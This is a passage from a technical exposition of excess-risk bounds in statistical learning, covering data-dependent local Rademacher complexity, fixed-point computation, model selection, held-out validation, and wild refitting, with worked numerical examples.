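An example shows where n^(−b/(1+b)) comes from. Suppose that a process repeats each value for a random time that exceeds t with probability of order t^(−(1+b)), so that β(k) is of order k^(−b). The longest repetition in a sample of size n has length of order n^(1/(1+b)), so it can shift a sample average by order n^(1/(1+b))/n = n^(−b/(1+b)), much as a single extreme noise value can.

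If the class is rich enough, the error from its complexity is larger than this shift, and dependence does not change the rate. With b = ½, the threshold is α = 3. For α = 1, dependence slows the rate from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/3), which at n = 1,000,000 is 0.01 instead of 0.001. For α = 4, the rate is n^(−1/4), or 0.03, with or without dependence.

These bounds cover the whole class. To localize them, Deb and Mukherjee add a second mixing condition, based on the correlation between functions of the past and functions of the future. The critical radius again solves an equation that balances δ² against the expected supremum over functions of norm at most δ. This gives excess-risk rates faster than n^(−1/2) even for some dependent samples.

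## Can the bound be computed from the sample alone?

The excess-risk bound for random inputs is 705r*/B plus a term of order x/n. An analyst cannot compute it from the sample alone, because the fixed point r* depends on the Rademacher complexity of the ball of functions f with ‖f − f0‖² ≤ r. This complexity is an average over all the samples that P could produce, and the ball is centred at the unknown f0 and defined by the population norm. The constants L and B are less of a problem, since L depends only on the loss and B = 1 for squared loss over a bounded convex class.

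### Replacing the three unknowns

The empirical Rademacher complexity ℜ̂(G) is the expected supremum of (1/n) Σ ε_i g(Z_i) over G when the data are held fixed and only the signs are random. Theorem 5.4 of Bartlett and colleagues uses it to define

ψ̂(r) = c₁ ℜ̂{f in F : ‖f − f̂‖_n² ≤ c₃r} + c₂x/n,

with c₁ = 2L max(B, 10L), c₂ = 11L² + c₁ and c₃ = 2,824 + 4B(11L + 27B)/c₂. Suppose that F is convex and its functions take values between −1 and 1. If r̂* is the fixed point of ψ̂, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x)

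R(f̂) − R(f0) ≤ 705r̂*/B + (11L + 27B)x/n.

The analyst now knows every quantity on the right-hand side. Since F is convex, it is star-shaped around each of its members, including f̂, so ψ̂ is sub-root.

The proof shows that r̂* is at least as large as r* with high probability. It first removes the average over samples. If the functions in G take values in an interval of length c, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−x)

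ℜ̂(G) ≥ ℜ(G) − √(cxℜ(G)/n).

The deviation shrinks as the complexity shrinks. For c = 2, n = 10,000, x = 3 and a complexity of 0.01, it is 0.0024, while the bounded difference inequality gives 0.024. The square root is at most ℜ(G)/2 + cx/(2n), so ℜ(G) ≤ 2ℜ̂(G) + cx/n.

We then use the comparison of norms from the section on new inputs to replace the population ball with an empirical ball of twice the squared radius. Above the critical level, this empirical ball contains the population ball, so its complexity is at least as large.

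The proof moves the centre from f0 to f̂ by applying the distribution-dependent bound to f̂. Apart from terms in x, this gives ‖f̂ − f0‖² ≤ 705r, so ‖f̂ − f0‖_n² ≤ 1,410r. By the triangle inequality, a function within √(2r) of f0 is within √(2r) + √(1,410r) of f̂. The square of this sum is about 1,518r, but the published proof uses the simpler bound (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² and gets 2,824r.

### How closely the two fixed points agree

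A computable fixed point is of little use if it shrinks more slowly than the true one. Theorem 4.2 of Bartlett and colleagues rules this out for a related complexity, centred at the zero function. Let G be a class of functions with values between −1 and 1, and let H be its star hull around zero. Take r* to be the fixed point of ℜ{h in H : ‖h‖² ≤ r}, and r̂* that of

20ℜ̂{h in H : ‖h‖_n² ≤ 2r} + 13x/n.

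If r* ≥ 26x/n, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x)

r* ≤ r̂* ≤ 3,969r*.

These constants are for B ≤ 10. The upper bound comes from applying the replacement steps in reverse. Its constant is large because multiplying a sub-root function by a constant a can multiply its fixed point by a². For linear functions with d coefficients, for example, the fixed point of √(rd/n) is d/n, while that of 20√(2rd/n) is 800d/n.

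The fixed point can be far too large, and no calculation from the sample can correct this in general. Bartlett and Mendelson describe a class for which it equals ¼ at every large n, although the excess risk of f̂ is about 1/n. For every sample, that class contains a function with true mean ¼ and sample mean 0. They also cite two classes that look identical on every finite sample, although the excess risk is typically of order 1/n for one and a constant for the other. A bound that uses only function values on the sample is the same for both classes, so it has to be large for both.

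### Computing the fixed point

Start from any r₀ ≥ r̂* and apply ψ̂ repeatedly, so that r₁ = ψ̂(r₀), r₂ = ψ̂(r₁) and so on. Lemma 6.1 of Bartlett and colleagues shows that the sequence never increases and converges as fast as Koltchinskii's iterative localization:

r̂* ≤ r_N ≤ (r₀/r̂*)^(1/2^N) r̂*.

If r₀ is 10,000 times r̂*, ten rounds bring r_N within 1 percent of r̂*. Each round in Koltchinskii's argument added a chance of failure. Here the rounds are only arithmetic on a function that the analyst already has, so they don't reduce the confidence level. Stopping early gives a larger bound that is still valid.

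Each round requires a value of ℜ̂, which can be estimated by drawing random signs, finding the largest signed average over functions in the ball, and averaging this maximum over m draws. For a convex class, each draw requires maximizing a linear function over a convex set. If the functions lie between −1 and 1, the estimate falls short of ℜ̂ by more than √(2x/(mn)) with probability at most e^(−x). With n = 10,000, m = 100 and x = 3, √(2x/(mn)) is about 0.0024. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (2020) derives tighter bounds for such simulated averages.

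For classification error, the search amounts to fitting random labels. Bartlett and colleagues show that the empirical complexity of the classifiers with training error at most b equals ½ minus the smallest error such a classifier can make on random labels, averaged over the labels. To handle the limit b, they add μ times the training error to the error on the random labels. For μ below 1, minimizing this sum is a weighted classification problem with the random labels as targets, where an observation has weight 1 + μ if its random label agrees with the real one and 1 − μ otherwise. An algorithm that minimizes weighted classification error can therefore compute an upper bound on the local complexity.

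### A kernel class

For kernel methods, a formula replaces the simulation. Let F be the functions with ‖f‖_H ≤ 1, for a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, and let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, whose entries are k(X_i, X_j)/n. The earlier kernel bound for Gaussian noise also holds for random signs:

ℜ̂{f in F : ‖f‖_n² ≤ r} ≤ √((2/n) Σ min(r, μ_j)).

For f in a ball around f̂, the difference f − f̂ is twice a function in F, so the complexity in Theorem 5.4 is at most 2√((2/n) Σ min(c₃r/4, μ_j)).

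If we omit the theorem's constants and take n = 10,000 and μ_j = 2^(−j), iterating the formula √((2/n) Σ min(r, μ_j)) from r = 1 gives 0.0141, 0.0045, 0.0028, 0.0023 and 0.0021, with a limit of 0.0020. The first value is the global complexity, so localization reduces it by a factor of 7.

The fixed point also has a simple upper bound. For any h, the sum is at most hr plus the sum T_h of the eigenvalues after the first h. Solving r² = (2/n)(hr + T_h) gives

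r ≤ 2h/n + √(2T_h/n),

and the analyst can choose the h that makes this smallest. In the example, h = 9 gives 0.0024. Taking h = 0 shows that the fixed point is never worse than of order 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the eigenvalues as a heuristic for choosing the kernel.

### Koltchinskii's version

Theorem 5.4 requires a convex class and a known B. Koltchinskii avoids both requirements by working with excess risk instead of distance. In place of the functions with excess risk at most δ, his data-dependent bound uses those whose empirical risk is within δ of the minimum. Let D̂(δ) be the largest empirical distance between the losses of two such functions, and let φ̂(δ) be the largest absolute signed average of a difference between two such losses, for a single draw of the signs. The bound then comes from the fixed-point equation for

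Û(δ) = K[φ̂(cδ) + D̂(cδ)√(x/n) + x/n].

This works because, above the critical level, every function's empirical excess risk is within a constant factor of its true excess risk. Koltchinskii proves that the resulting level lies between two distribution-dependent levels, which in many problems differ only by a constant factor. The failure probability includes a term for each shell. With doubling shells and a critical level of 0.0001, it is about 72e^(−x), so 95 percent confidence requires x = 7.3. However, the constants K and c are unspecified, so the theorem gives the bound's rate but not its numerical value.

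The critical level can also be much larger than the excess risk when several functions tie for the smallest risk. Suppose that each observation consists of N + 1 fair coin flips and that the jth loss is the result of the jth flip. All the losses have mean ½, so the excess risk of f̂ is zero. But the distance between the losses does not shrink with δ, and the critical level is at least of order √((log N)/n). Koltchinskii found a finer distribution-dependent quantity that gives order 1/n here. He reports in *Rejoinder* (Koltchinskii, 2006), his reply to the paper's discussants, that he could not find a version that depends only on the data.

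### Choosing among models

A computable bound may also help us choose between function classes. Let F_1 ⊂ F_2 ⊂ … be nested classes, and let f̂_k be the empirical risk minimizer over F_k. The training error of f̂_k never increases with k, so choosing by training error alone favours larger classes. We therefore add a penalty that grows with the complexity of the class.

The *Rejoinder* gives a short proof that this works, based on an observation of Bartlett's. Let δ_1 ≤ δ_2 ≤ … be bounds such that, for every k and every f in F_k, the excess risk within F_k is at most twice the empirical excess risk plus δ_k, and the same holds with the two excess risks exchanged. Choose the k that minimizes R_n(f̂_k) + 4δ_k. Then for every j

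R(f̂_k) ≤ min{R(f) : f in F_j} + 9δ_j.

The chosen function thus does nearly as well as if the best class had been known in advance. The proof has two cases. If j ≥ k, then by the choice of k, R_n(f̂_k) exceeds R_n(f̂_j) by at most 4(δ_j − δ_k). Since f̂_k also belongs to F_j, its excess risk there is at most twice this amount plus δ_j, which is no more than 9δ_j. If j < k, then either δ_k is at most 9δ_j, or F_k reduced the training error so much that its minimum risk must be lower than that of F_j by at least δ_k.

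Penalties for classes that are not nested are harder to design. One of Koltchinskii's penalties includes a term equal to √(x/n) times the square root of the smallest training error. This term is of order 1/√n unless that error is close to zero. Another penalty avoids this term but requires the analyst to know how the variance depends on the excess risk. That relationship is known for least squares, but in classification it depends on the unknown margin. For nested classes, Koltchinskii also proposes a comparison rule that picks the smallest class whose minimum training error is within a data-dependent threshold of that of every larger class. This rule adapts to the margin without requiring the analyst to know it.

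### What the constants do to the bound

For squared loss with |f(X) − Y| ≤ 1, we have L = 2 and B = 1. The constants in Theorem 5.4 are then c₁ = 80, c₂ = 124 and c₃ ≈ 2,826. For linear functions with d coefficients, the local complexity is at most √(c₃rd/n). Leaving out the terms in x, the fixed point of 80√(2,826rd/n) is 1.8 × 10⁷ d/n, and multiplying by 705 gives

R(f̂) − R(f0) ≤ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ d/n.

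The excess risk cannot exceed 1, so with ten coefficients the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 130 billion observations.

The distribution-dependent bound for the same problem was 2,820d/n, so removing the unknowns multiplied it by about 4.5 million. A factor of 1,600 comes from c₁, which is 80 here and was 2 in the earlier bound. The remaining factor of 2,826 comes from the larger ball around f̂. The radius of that ball depends on how far f̂ may be from f0, so the constant 705 enters the bound twice. Reducing this constant would tighten the bound a great deal, as the table shows for d = 10.

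| Bound | Leading term | Below 1 from about |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-dependent | 2,820d/n | n = 28,200 |
| Theorem 5.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ d/n | n = 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Theorem 5.4 with 200 in place of 705 | 1.0 × 10⁹ d/n | n = 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Theorem 5.4 with 7 in place of 705 | 1.5 × 10⁶ d/n | n = 1.5 × 10⁷ |

Both smaller constants come from the section on new inputs, but 7 would require a star-shaped class of loss differences.

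The bound is loose even for a class with a single function, where the excess risk is zero. The local complexity of this class is zero, so r̂* = 124x/n. At 95 percent confidence, x = 4.4 and the bound is about 383,000/n.

In the kernel example, the constants also cancel the effect of localization. The ball restricts the sum of eigenvalues only if c₃r/4 is below the largest eigenvalue, ½, which requires r < 0.0007. At n = 10,000, the fixed point is 2.3 and the bound is about 1,600. The fixed point falls below 0.0007 only when n reaches about 100 billion. Until then, the local bound is the same as a global one.

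Using the bound as a penalty for model selection would lead to the smallest model in almost any application. With the factor of 4 from the *Rejoinder*, each additional coefficient would have to reduce the training error by 5 × 10¹⁰/n to be included. The average gap between the training error and the error on new responses at the same inputs grows by only 2σ²/n per coefficient.

Bartlett and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants and expected further work to improve them. Several discussants of Koltchinskii's paper objected that such constants make complexity penalties useless in practice. Koltchinskii largely agreed, but thought that sharper constants were "only a matter of time". He studied local complexities mainly because they show what makes a problem hard, such as the dimension, the margin or the eigenvalues of a kernel.

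Later work has much smaller constants for a related problem. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, consider classifiers that predict the sign of f(X) for labels of +1 and −1. Let m_ρ be the fraction of the sample with Y f(X) below a chosen margin ρ. Their covering-number theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, every f in the class has a classification error of at most

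m_ρ + 2√(m_ρC/n) + 4C/n, where C = log N + log(4/η).

Here N is the expected number of balls needed to cover the class on 2n points, at a scale proportional to ρ. With n = 10,000, m_ρ = 0.05, log N = 100 and η = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Cortes and colleagues also use peeling to prove a version with Rademacher complexities. This version recovers a 2010 bound by Srebro and colleagues, with better constants. These results bound the risk, not the excess risk. N also depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst must bound N from knowledge of the class.

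*Local Rademacher Complexity Bounds based on Covering Numbers* (2015) gives sharper estimates of the local complexity when the entropy is known. These can reduce the fixed point, but they don't change the constant 705 in Theorem 5.4.

### A held-out set

Keeping some data aside avoids these constants altogether. Suppose that an analyst fits f̂ on n observations and then computes its average loss on 10,000 others. Given the training data, f̂ is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the held-out average is within

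√(log(2/0.05)/20,000) = 0.014

of R(f̂) with 95 percent probability. The richness of F plays no part in this, F need not be convex, and f̂ need not be the exact minimizer.

The held-out average estimates the risk of f̂, not its excess risk. If it is 0.20, the best function in F might have a risk of 0.19 or 0.05. To bound the excess risk from above, we also need a lower bound on R(f0), and the training error provides one. Since f̂ minimizes the training error, R_n(f̂) ≤ R_n(f0). The function f0 does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as well. With probability at least 1 − η,

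R(f0) ≥ R_n(f̂) − √(log(1/η)/(2n)).

Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning*, study lower bounds of this kind and extend them to unbounded losses. They point out that the confidence does not depend on the number of parameters, so a moderate sample can be enough to show that a class is inadequate. A matching upper bound on the minimal risk is harder to obtain. They prove one by peeling, but it requires a sample size much larger than a measure of the dimension of the parameter set.

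With 10,000 observations in each set, the two inequalities together imply that the excess risk is at most the held-out error minus the training error, plus 0.027, with 95 percent probability. The analyst can compute this bound for any class and any loss between 0 and 1, but it is far from tight. For linear regression with ten coefficients and noise variance 0.1, the true excess risk is about 0.0001. The difference between the two errors averages only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the bound comes from the 0.027. That term shrinks like 1/√n, so the bound of Theorem 5.4 eventually becomes smaller than this one, but only from about 2 × 10²¹ observations in each set. If F can fit the training data perfectly, the training error is zero and the bound on the excess risk is no better than the bound on the risk.

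Held-out data can compare two fitted functions more precisely. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.02, Bernstein's inequality shows that 10,000 points are enough to estimate the difference in their risks to within about 0.001. When one function is f̂ and the other is a member of F that does better, this gives a lower bound on the excess risk of f̂.

Holding out data for validation leaves a smaller training set. If an analyst with 20,000 observations holds out half of them, the expected excess risk of linear regression doubles, and an error of order n^(−2/3) rises by 59 percent. Refitting on all the data afterwards recovers the accuracy, but the held-out estimate is then for the earlier fit. Methods that use every observation for both fitting and assessment, such as wild refitting, avoid shrinking the training set. Koltchinskii also mentions a point raised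 by Gilles Blanchard and Pascal Massart, that validation on separate data is harder to justify when the observations are independent but come from different distributions.

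## Can refitting the model on perturbed data give a bound?

Holding out data shrinks the training set, and a local Rademacher bound requires an explicit description of the function class. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (Wainwright, 2025) proposes a method that avoids both problems. The analyst adds artificial noise to the predictions of f̂, trains the same method again on the result, and measures how closely the new fit follows the noise. The residuals of the first fit set the size of the noise, and its signs are random, as in the wild bootstrap, an older resampling method.

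We return to squared loss and fixed inputs. The responses are Y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i, where the noise values ξ_i are independent but their distributions may vary with the input. The best function f0 is the member of F closest to f* in the empirical norm, so the method would return f0 if the responses had no noise.

### Optimism

The training error R_n(f̂) is the average of (ξ_i − (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)))². Expanding the square and rearranging gives

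‖f̂ − f*‖_n² = [R_n(f̂) − R_n(f*)] + 2 Opt, where Opt = (1/n) Σ ξ_i (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)).

The left-hand side is the excess risk relative to f*, and the bracket is the empirical excess risk. Opt is the optimism of f̂, which measures how much f̂ has fit the noise. If F contains f*, the bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it gives the basic inequality.

The analyst knows R_n(f̂) but not R_n(f*), the average squared noise. The analyst doesn't need R_n(f*) when F contains f*, because we can drop the bracket, or when ranking several methods on the same data, because R_n(f*) is the same for all of them. Otherwise, the analyst needs a separate estimate of the noise level.

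### The three steps

Wild refitting replaces the unknown noise in Opt with noise that the analyst creates.

1. Compute the residuals ξ̂_i = Y_i − h(x_i), where h is a pilot estimate of f*. The simplest choice is h = f̂.
2. Draw independent random signs ε_i and form the wild responses f̂(x_i) + ρε_iξ̂_i, where the noise scale ρ is a positive number.
3. Train the same method on the wild responses. Call the result f̂_ρ.

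Each residual stays at its own input, so if the real noise is larger in one region, the artificial noise is too. The wild optimism is

Opt_ρ = (1/n) Σ ε_iξ̂_i (f̂_ρ(x_i) − f̂(x_i)),

and the analyst knows every term in it. Bootstrap methods usually average over many refits, but here the guarantees apply to a single draw of the signs.

### Why the refit solves a localized maximization

Let W(r) be the supremum of (1/n) Σ ε_iξ̂_i (f(x_i) − f̂(x_i)) over all f in F with ‖f − f̂‖_n ≤ r. This is a local complexity centred at f̂, for one draw of the signs. Computing it directly would require searching the part of F within distance r of f̂.

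The refit carries out this search. If we expand the average squared distance between the wild responses and f, and drop the terms that don't depend on f, we find that f̂_ρ minimizes

½‖f − f̂‖_n² − (ρ/n) Σ ε_iξ̂_i (f(x_i) − f̂(x_i)).

Let r_ρ = ‖f̂_ρ − f̂‖_n. If some other function within distance r_ρ of f̂ had a larger noise term than f̂_ρ, it would make this expression smaller, which is impossible. Hence

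Opt_ρ = W(r_ρ).

This is Wainwright's Lemma 1. The argument needs no convexity, but f̂_ρ has to be an exact minimizer. Changing ρ lets the analyst compute W at different radii without knowing anything about F.

For linear functions with d coefficients, f̂_ρ − f̂ is ρ times the projection of the sign-flipped residuals. If s is the empirical norm of that projection, then r_ρ = ρs, W(r) = rs and Opt_ρ = ρs². When d is much smaller than n and the noise has variance σ², both s² and the true optimism are about σ²d/n, so Opt_ρ roughly equals the true optimism at ρ = 1.

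### Bounding the true optimism

Theorem 1 assumes that the noise values are independent and that each has a distribution symmetric around zero. Let r be a radius with ‖f̂ − f0‖_n ≤ r, and choose ρ so that r_ρ = 2r. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t²),

Opt ≤ Opt_ρ + (3r + ‖f0 − f*‖_n) · 2Mt/√n + A(2r).

Here M is the largest |ξ_i|, and A is the pilot error,

A(r) = sup { (1/n) Σ ε_i (h(x_i) − f*(x_i))(f(x_i) − f̂(x_i)) : f in F, ‖f − f̂‖_n ≤ r }.

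If the true noise is symmetric, flipping its signs at random leaves its distribution unchanged. Without symmetry, the bounds still hold with larger constants. The radius doubles because a function within r of f0 can be as far as 2r from f̂. In a class that is not convex, r_ρ may skip 2r as ρ grows, but a larger distance also gives a valid bound because W never decreases.

The noise may have heavy tails, since the bound depends on its distribution only through M. If the noise has more than two finite moments, M grows more slowly than √n, so the term containing M/√n vanishes as n grows.

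### How the proof handles the unknown radius

To use Theorem 1, the analyst needs an upper bound on r̂ = ‖f̂ − f0‖_n. Theorem 2 provides one if the fitting method is firmly non-expansive around f*. Write T(v) for the function that the method fits to responses v, and f*(x) for the vector of noiseless responses. For every vector u of perturbations, the condition requires

‖T(f*(x) + u) − T(f*(x))‖_n² ≤ (1/n) Σ u_i (T(f*(x) + u)(x_i) − T(f*(x))(x_i)).

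Least squares over a convex set satisfies this by the obtuse-angle property of projections. Theorem 2 then states that for any t ≥ 3, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²),

r̂² ≤ max(W((2 + 1/t)r̂), t⁴/n) + 9Mr̂²/t + A,

where A is the pilot error at radius (2 + 1/t)r̂. (The printed theorem has 6 instead of 9, but the steps of its proof give a constant of up to 8.7.)

The proof starts by putting the actual noise into the non-expansive condition. Let Z(r) be the supremum of (1/n) Σ ξ_i (f(x_i) − f0(x_i)) over all f in F within distance r of f0. The condition gives r̂² ≤ Z(r̂), which is the basic inequality without its factor of ½.

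With the absolute values |ξ_i| held fixed, only the signs of the noise are random. Let Z̄(r) be the average of Z(r) over the signs. For fixed r, Z(r) is a convex function of the signs with Lipschitz constant Mr/√n, so concentration gives Z(r) ≤ Z̄(r) + 2Mr²/t, except with probability exp(−nr²/t²).

Peeling extends this to the random radius r̂. The shells start at t²/√n and grow by a factor of 1 + 1/t instead of doubling. Their failure probabilities add up to at most e^(−t²), and the result is

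Z(r) ≤ Z̄((1 + 1/t)r) + 4Mr²/t for every r ≥ t²/√n.

If r̂ is below t²/√n, its square is at most t⁴/n, which explains that term in the theorem.

The last step is to replace Z̄ with a quantity the analyst can compute. Moving the centre from f0 to f̂ increases the radius by r̂ and adds a term that averages to zero over new random signs. Applying concentration again replaces the average over signs with the single draw used in the refit. Finally, the noise satisfies ξ_i = ξ̂_i + (h(x_i) − f*(x_i)), so replacing it with the residuals ξ̂_i adds at most the pilot error.

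### Choosing the noise scale where two curves cross

If we ignore the remainder terms, Theorem 2 becomes r̂² ≤ W(2r̂). For a convex class, W is concave and W(0) = 0, so W(r)/r never increases. If r̂ is larger than r_ρ, it follows that

r̂ ≤ W(2r̂)/r̂ ≤ W(2r_ρ)/r_ρ ≤ 2W(r_ρ)/r_ρ.

So for every ρ,

r̂ ≤ max(r_ρ, 2W(r_ρ)/r_ρ).

As ρ increases, r_ρ rises and 2W(r_ρ)/r_ρ falls. The bound is smallest where the two curves cross, at r_ρ² = 2W(r_ρ). This equation has the same form as the one for the critical radius, but the analyst can solve it by refitting at several values of ρ. Each refit takes one run of the method, so the total computation depends on how many values the search tries.

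For linear functions, the curves are ρs and 2s, so they cross at ρ = 2 and give r̂² ≤ 4s², or about 4σ²d/n. If F contains f*, this bounds the excess risk without Theorem 1. With d = 10, σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.04, compared with an exact expected error of 0.01 and a peeled bound of 0.64. The 0.04 leaves out the remainder terms, which the peeled bound includes.

If F might not contain f*, the analyst uses the radius at the crossing as r in Theorem 1 and refits until r_ρ = 2r. In the linear example, this takes ρ = 4. Theorem 1 applies only to a radius fixed in advance, so a radius computed from the same data requires another peeling step.

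For any convex class, the crossing cannot occur below ρ = 2, because it requires r_ρ² to reach 2W(r_ρ) and the projection property gives r_ρ² ≤ ρW(r_ρ).

### What the analyst cannot observe

The largest noise value M appears in both theorems. In the linear example with normal noise and n = 1,000, M is typically about 3.4. Even if we knew that r̂ = 0.1, the term with M in Theorem 1 would be 0.13 at 95 percent confidence, whereas the optimism is about 0.01.

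The effect on Theorem 2 is larger. The term 9Mr̂²/t must be smaller than r̂², so t must exceed 9M, or about 31, which makes t⁴/n about 900 at n = 1,000. Measuring the responses in different units changes the balance between these two terms, because t⁴/n does not scale with the responses. With the most favourable units and t = 3, the remainder is about 4,900M²/n. This is 57 at n = 1,000 and 1 at n = 100,000, where the exact errors are 0.01 and 0.0001. For richer classes, the error shrinks more slowly than M²/n, so the remainder eventually becomes smaller than the error. At ordinary sample sizes, the theory supports using the crossing point as an estimate, but not as a bound with a known confidence level.

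The pilot error depends on the unknown f*. It has the same form as W, with the pilot's error h(x_i) − f*(x_i) in place of the residual. Wainwright therefore expects it to be smaller than the wild optimism when the pilot's errors are smaller than the noise, but does not prove this. In linear regression with h = f̂, the ratio of the two is about √(d/n), or 0.1 in the example.

The approximation error ‖f0 − f*‖_n appears directly in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 bounds only the distance to f0, so a small bound does not imply that F contains a good approximation to f*.

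To get a guarantee from the output, a user must therefore assume that the noise is independent and symmetric with a known bound on its size, that the method is non-expansive and finds exact minimizers, and that the pilot's error has a known bound. The user must also either assume that F contains f* or know the noise level and a bound on the approximation error.

### Can a trained neural network meet these conditions?

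Wild refitting only requires rerunning the training procedure, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But the non-expansive condition concerns the function that training would return on noiseless responses, and nobody can observe that function. Wainwright notes that the condition can hold locally for some sets that are not convex. It fails for others, such as the class containing only the constants +1 and −1. Suppose that f* is a small constant c > 0, so that f0 = +1. Lowering every response by 2c changes the fit to −1. The left-hand side of the condition is then 4, which exceeds the right-hand side, 4c.

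The functions that a fixed-size network can represent generally do not form a convex set either. Training twice on the same responses from different random initial weights usually gives different functions, but the condition allows no change when u = 0. Fixing the random seed removes this problem but does not show that the condition holds for nonzero u.

A refit can show that the condition fails around f̂. If the method returns f̂ when trained on its own predictions, the condition around f̂ would imply r_ρ² ≤ ρ Opt_ρ, and the analyst can compute both sides. Even if this inequality holds, it does not prove the condition around f*.

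If the refit stops before reaching the minimum, its noise term may be well below W(r_ρ). The wild optimism is then too small, and so is the resulting bound.

The method fails if a network fits every training response exactly and also serves as the pilot. All the residuals are zero, so the wild responses equal the original ones and the wild optimism is zero for every ρ, while the true optimism is the average squared noise. A smoother pilot would give nonzero residuals, but the result would depend on how accurate that pilot is. Neither Wainwright nor the later extensions show that an ordinary trained network meets all the conditions.

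### Experiments with smoothing, motion capture and images

Wainwright's experiments use known functions, so the estimates can be compared with the true errors. In a one-dimensional example, the true function is a three-level step function, which Wainwright smooths by increasing amounts. Two methods estimate it from noisy values at evenly spaced points. Tikhonov smoothing penalizes the squared differences between neighbouring fitted values, and total-variation smoothing penalizes their absolute differences. As the true function becomes smoother, the error of Tikhonov smoothing falls and that of total variation rises. The wild estimates follow both trends at ρ = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so they can help choose between the methods.

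The motion-capture experiment reconstructs a moving person in three dimensions from two-dimensional views. It tracks 41 points over 238 frames, so 29,274 unknown coordinates are estimated from 19,516 observed ones. Wainwright added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 and fitted the unknown coordinates by least squares, with a limit on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of their matrix. This limit favours motions that combine a few basic shapes. With a limit of 900 the reconstructed figure spins wildly, and with a limit of 200 it shrinks. From nine limits between 200 and 900, wild refitting with ρ = 1.2 selected about 330. The theory bounds the error in the two-dimensional views, since those are the responses.

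The image experiments use a denoising method whose penalty comes from a deep neural network. The analyst has to choose how strongly to smooth. For each image, Wainwright tried ρ = 1.0, 1.15 and 1.30.

| Noise | Scale sufficient for an upper bound | Error after choosing the smoothing with this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.15 | Equal to that of the best possible choice |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.30 | Closest to the best among the three scales |
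| Much larger in a central band | 1.30 | Closest among the three, but worse than the best at high noise levels |

With Student noise and ρ = 1.0, the estimated error was far too low and even negative for some amounts of smoothing. The sufficient scale differed between images, and finding it required the true error, which a user would not have.

All the scales in these experiments are below 2, the smallest value at which the two curves can cross for a convex class. Linear regression suggests why they can still work. If every input has the same influence on its own fitted value, the wild optimism averages ρσ²(d/n)(1 − d/n), while the true optimism averages σ²d/n. The extra factor 1 − d/n appears because f̂ has already fitted part of the noise, which leaves the residuals smaller than the noise. A scale of 1/(1 − d/n), which is 1.25 when d/n = 0.2, makes the two averages equal, but that does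 not give an upper bound with high probability.

The theorems cover constraints but not other penalties, so they also don't apply to the smoothing and image experiments. A method with a smoothing penalty usually changes f̂ further when trained on its own predictions. The refit's criterion also includes the penalty, so Lemma 1 no longer holds.

### Other loss functions

*Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, September 2025) extended wild refitting to Bregman losses. A convex function φ defines the Bregman loss φ(y) − φ(u) − φ′(u)(y − u) for predicting u when the response is y. Taking φ(u) = u² gives the squared loss. With Bregman losses, f* is still the mean response at each input.

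In the expansion of a Bregman loss, the noise multiplies the difference φ′(f̂) − φ′(f*) instead of f̂ − f*. The refit therefore changes the responses on the scale of φ′, so that the wild response Y_i° satisfies

φ′(Y_i°) = φ′(f̂(x_i)) − ρε_iξ̂_i.

Hu and Simchi-Levi assume symmetric noise, a version of the non-expansive condition for φ, and a second derivative φ″ between positive constants α and β. The refit has to move 3√(β/α) r instead of 2r, with distance measured by the square root of the average loss. Their example for predicting a probability uses φ(p) = −√p − √(1 − p). If the probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, φ″ ranges from 1.4 to 250, so the refit has to move 40r. The symmetric noise assumption also fails for a 0-or-1 response unless the probability is ½.

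This bound contains the whole training error R_n(f̂) instead of R_n(f̂) − R_n(f*). For squared loss with noise variance σ², the bound stays near σ² or above for any method that does not overfit, however large n is. If α is smaller than β, the wild optimism also contains a non-vanishing term of order σ².

A second paper with the same main title, by Hu and Simchi-Levi (November 2025), avoids several of these restrictions. It covers losses that are smooth and strongly convex in the prediction, and it needs no symmetry because the analyst refits twice, with opposite signs. The derivative of the loss at f* must be sub-Gaussian, so a term of order σ√(log n) can replace M. The bound uses the difference R_n(f̂) − R_n(f*), which we can drop if F contains f*. In that case the method also need not be non-expansive, but F must be convex.

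The November paper also proves that the pilot error is at most a constant times the wild optimism. The proof assumes that F can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely. But with distinct inputs, least squares over such a class fits all n responses exactly, so the excess risk relative to f* equals the average squared noise. The assumption used to bound the pilot error therefore rules out a small excess risk. Both papers leave experiments to future work.

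### New inputs and smaller refits

Refitting a large model on all its training data can take too much computation. In *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) therefore refit on small subsamples, and they also aim to bound the error at new inputs. In each of K rounds, the analyst draws m = n^β of the observations without replacement, where β is now a number below 1. The analyst then makes two versions of f̂'s predictions at these m inputs, one with artificial noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and refits on each. The average wild optimism over the rounds replaces the wild optimism of a full refit.

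Using fewer observations loosens the bound. For linear functions, the maximum over a subsample at a given radius is larger by a factor of about √(n/m), which is 5.3 for n = 4,000 and β = 0.6. The leading term then shrinks like n^(−0.8) instead of 1/n. If the noise is bounded by τ, the sampling of subsets adds a further term,

32rτ√(log(K/η)/K),

where η is a small failure probability. For r = 0.1, τ = 1, K = 30 and η = 0.01, this is 1.65, while r² is 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2 million rounds.

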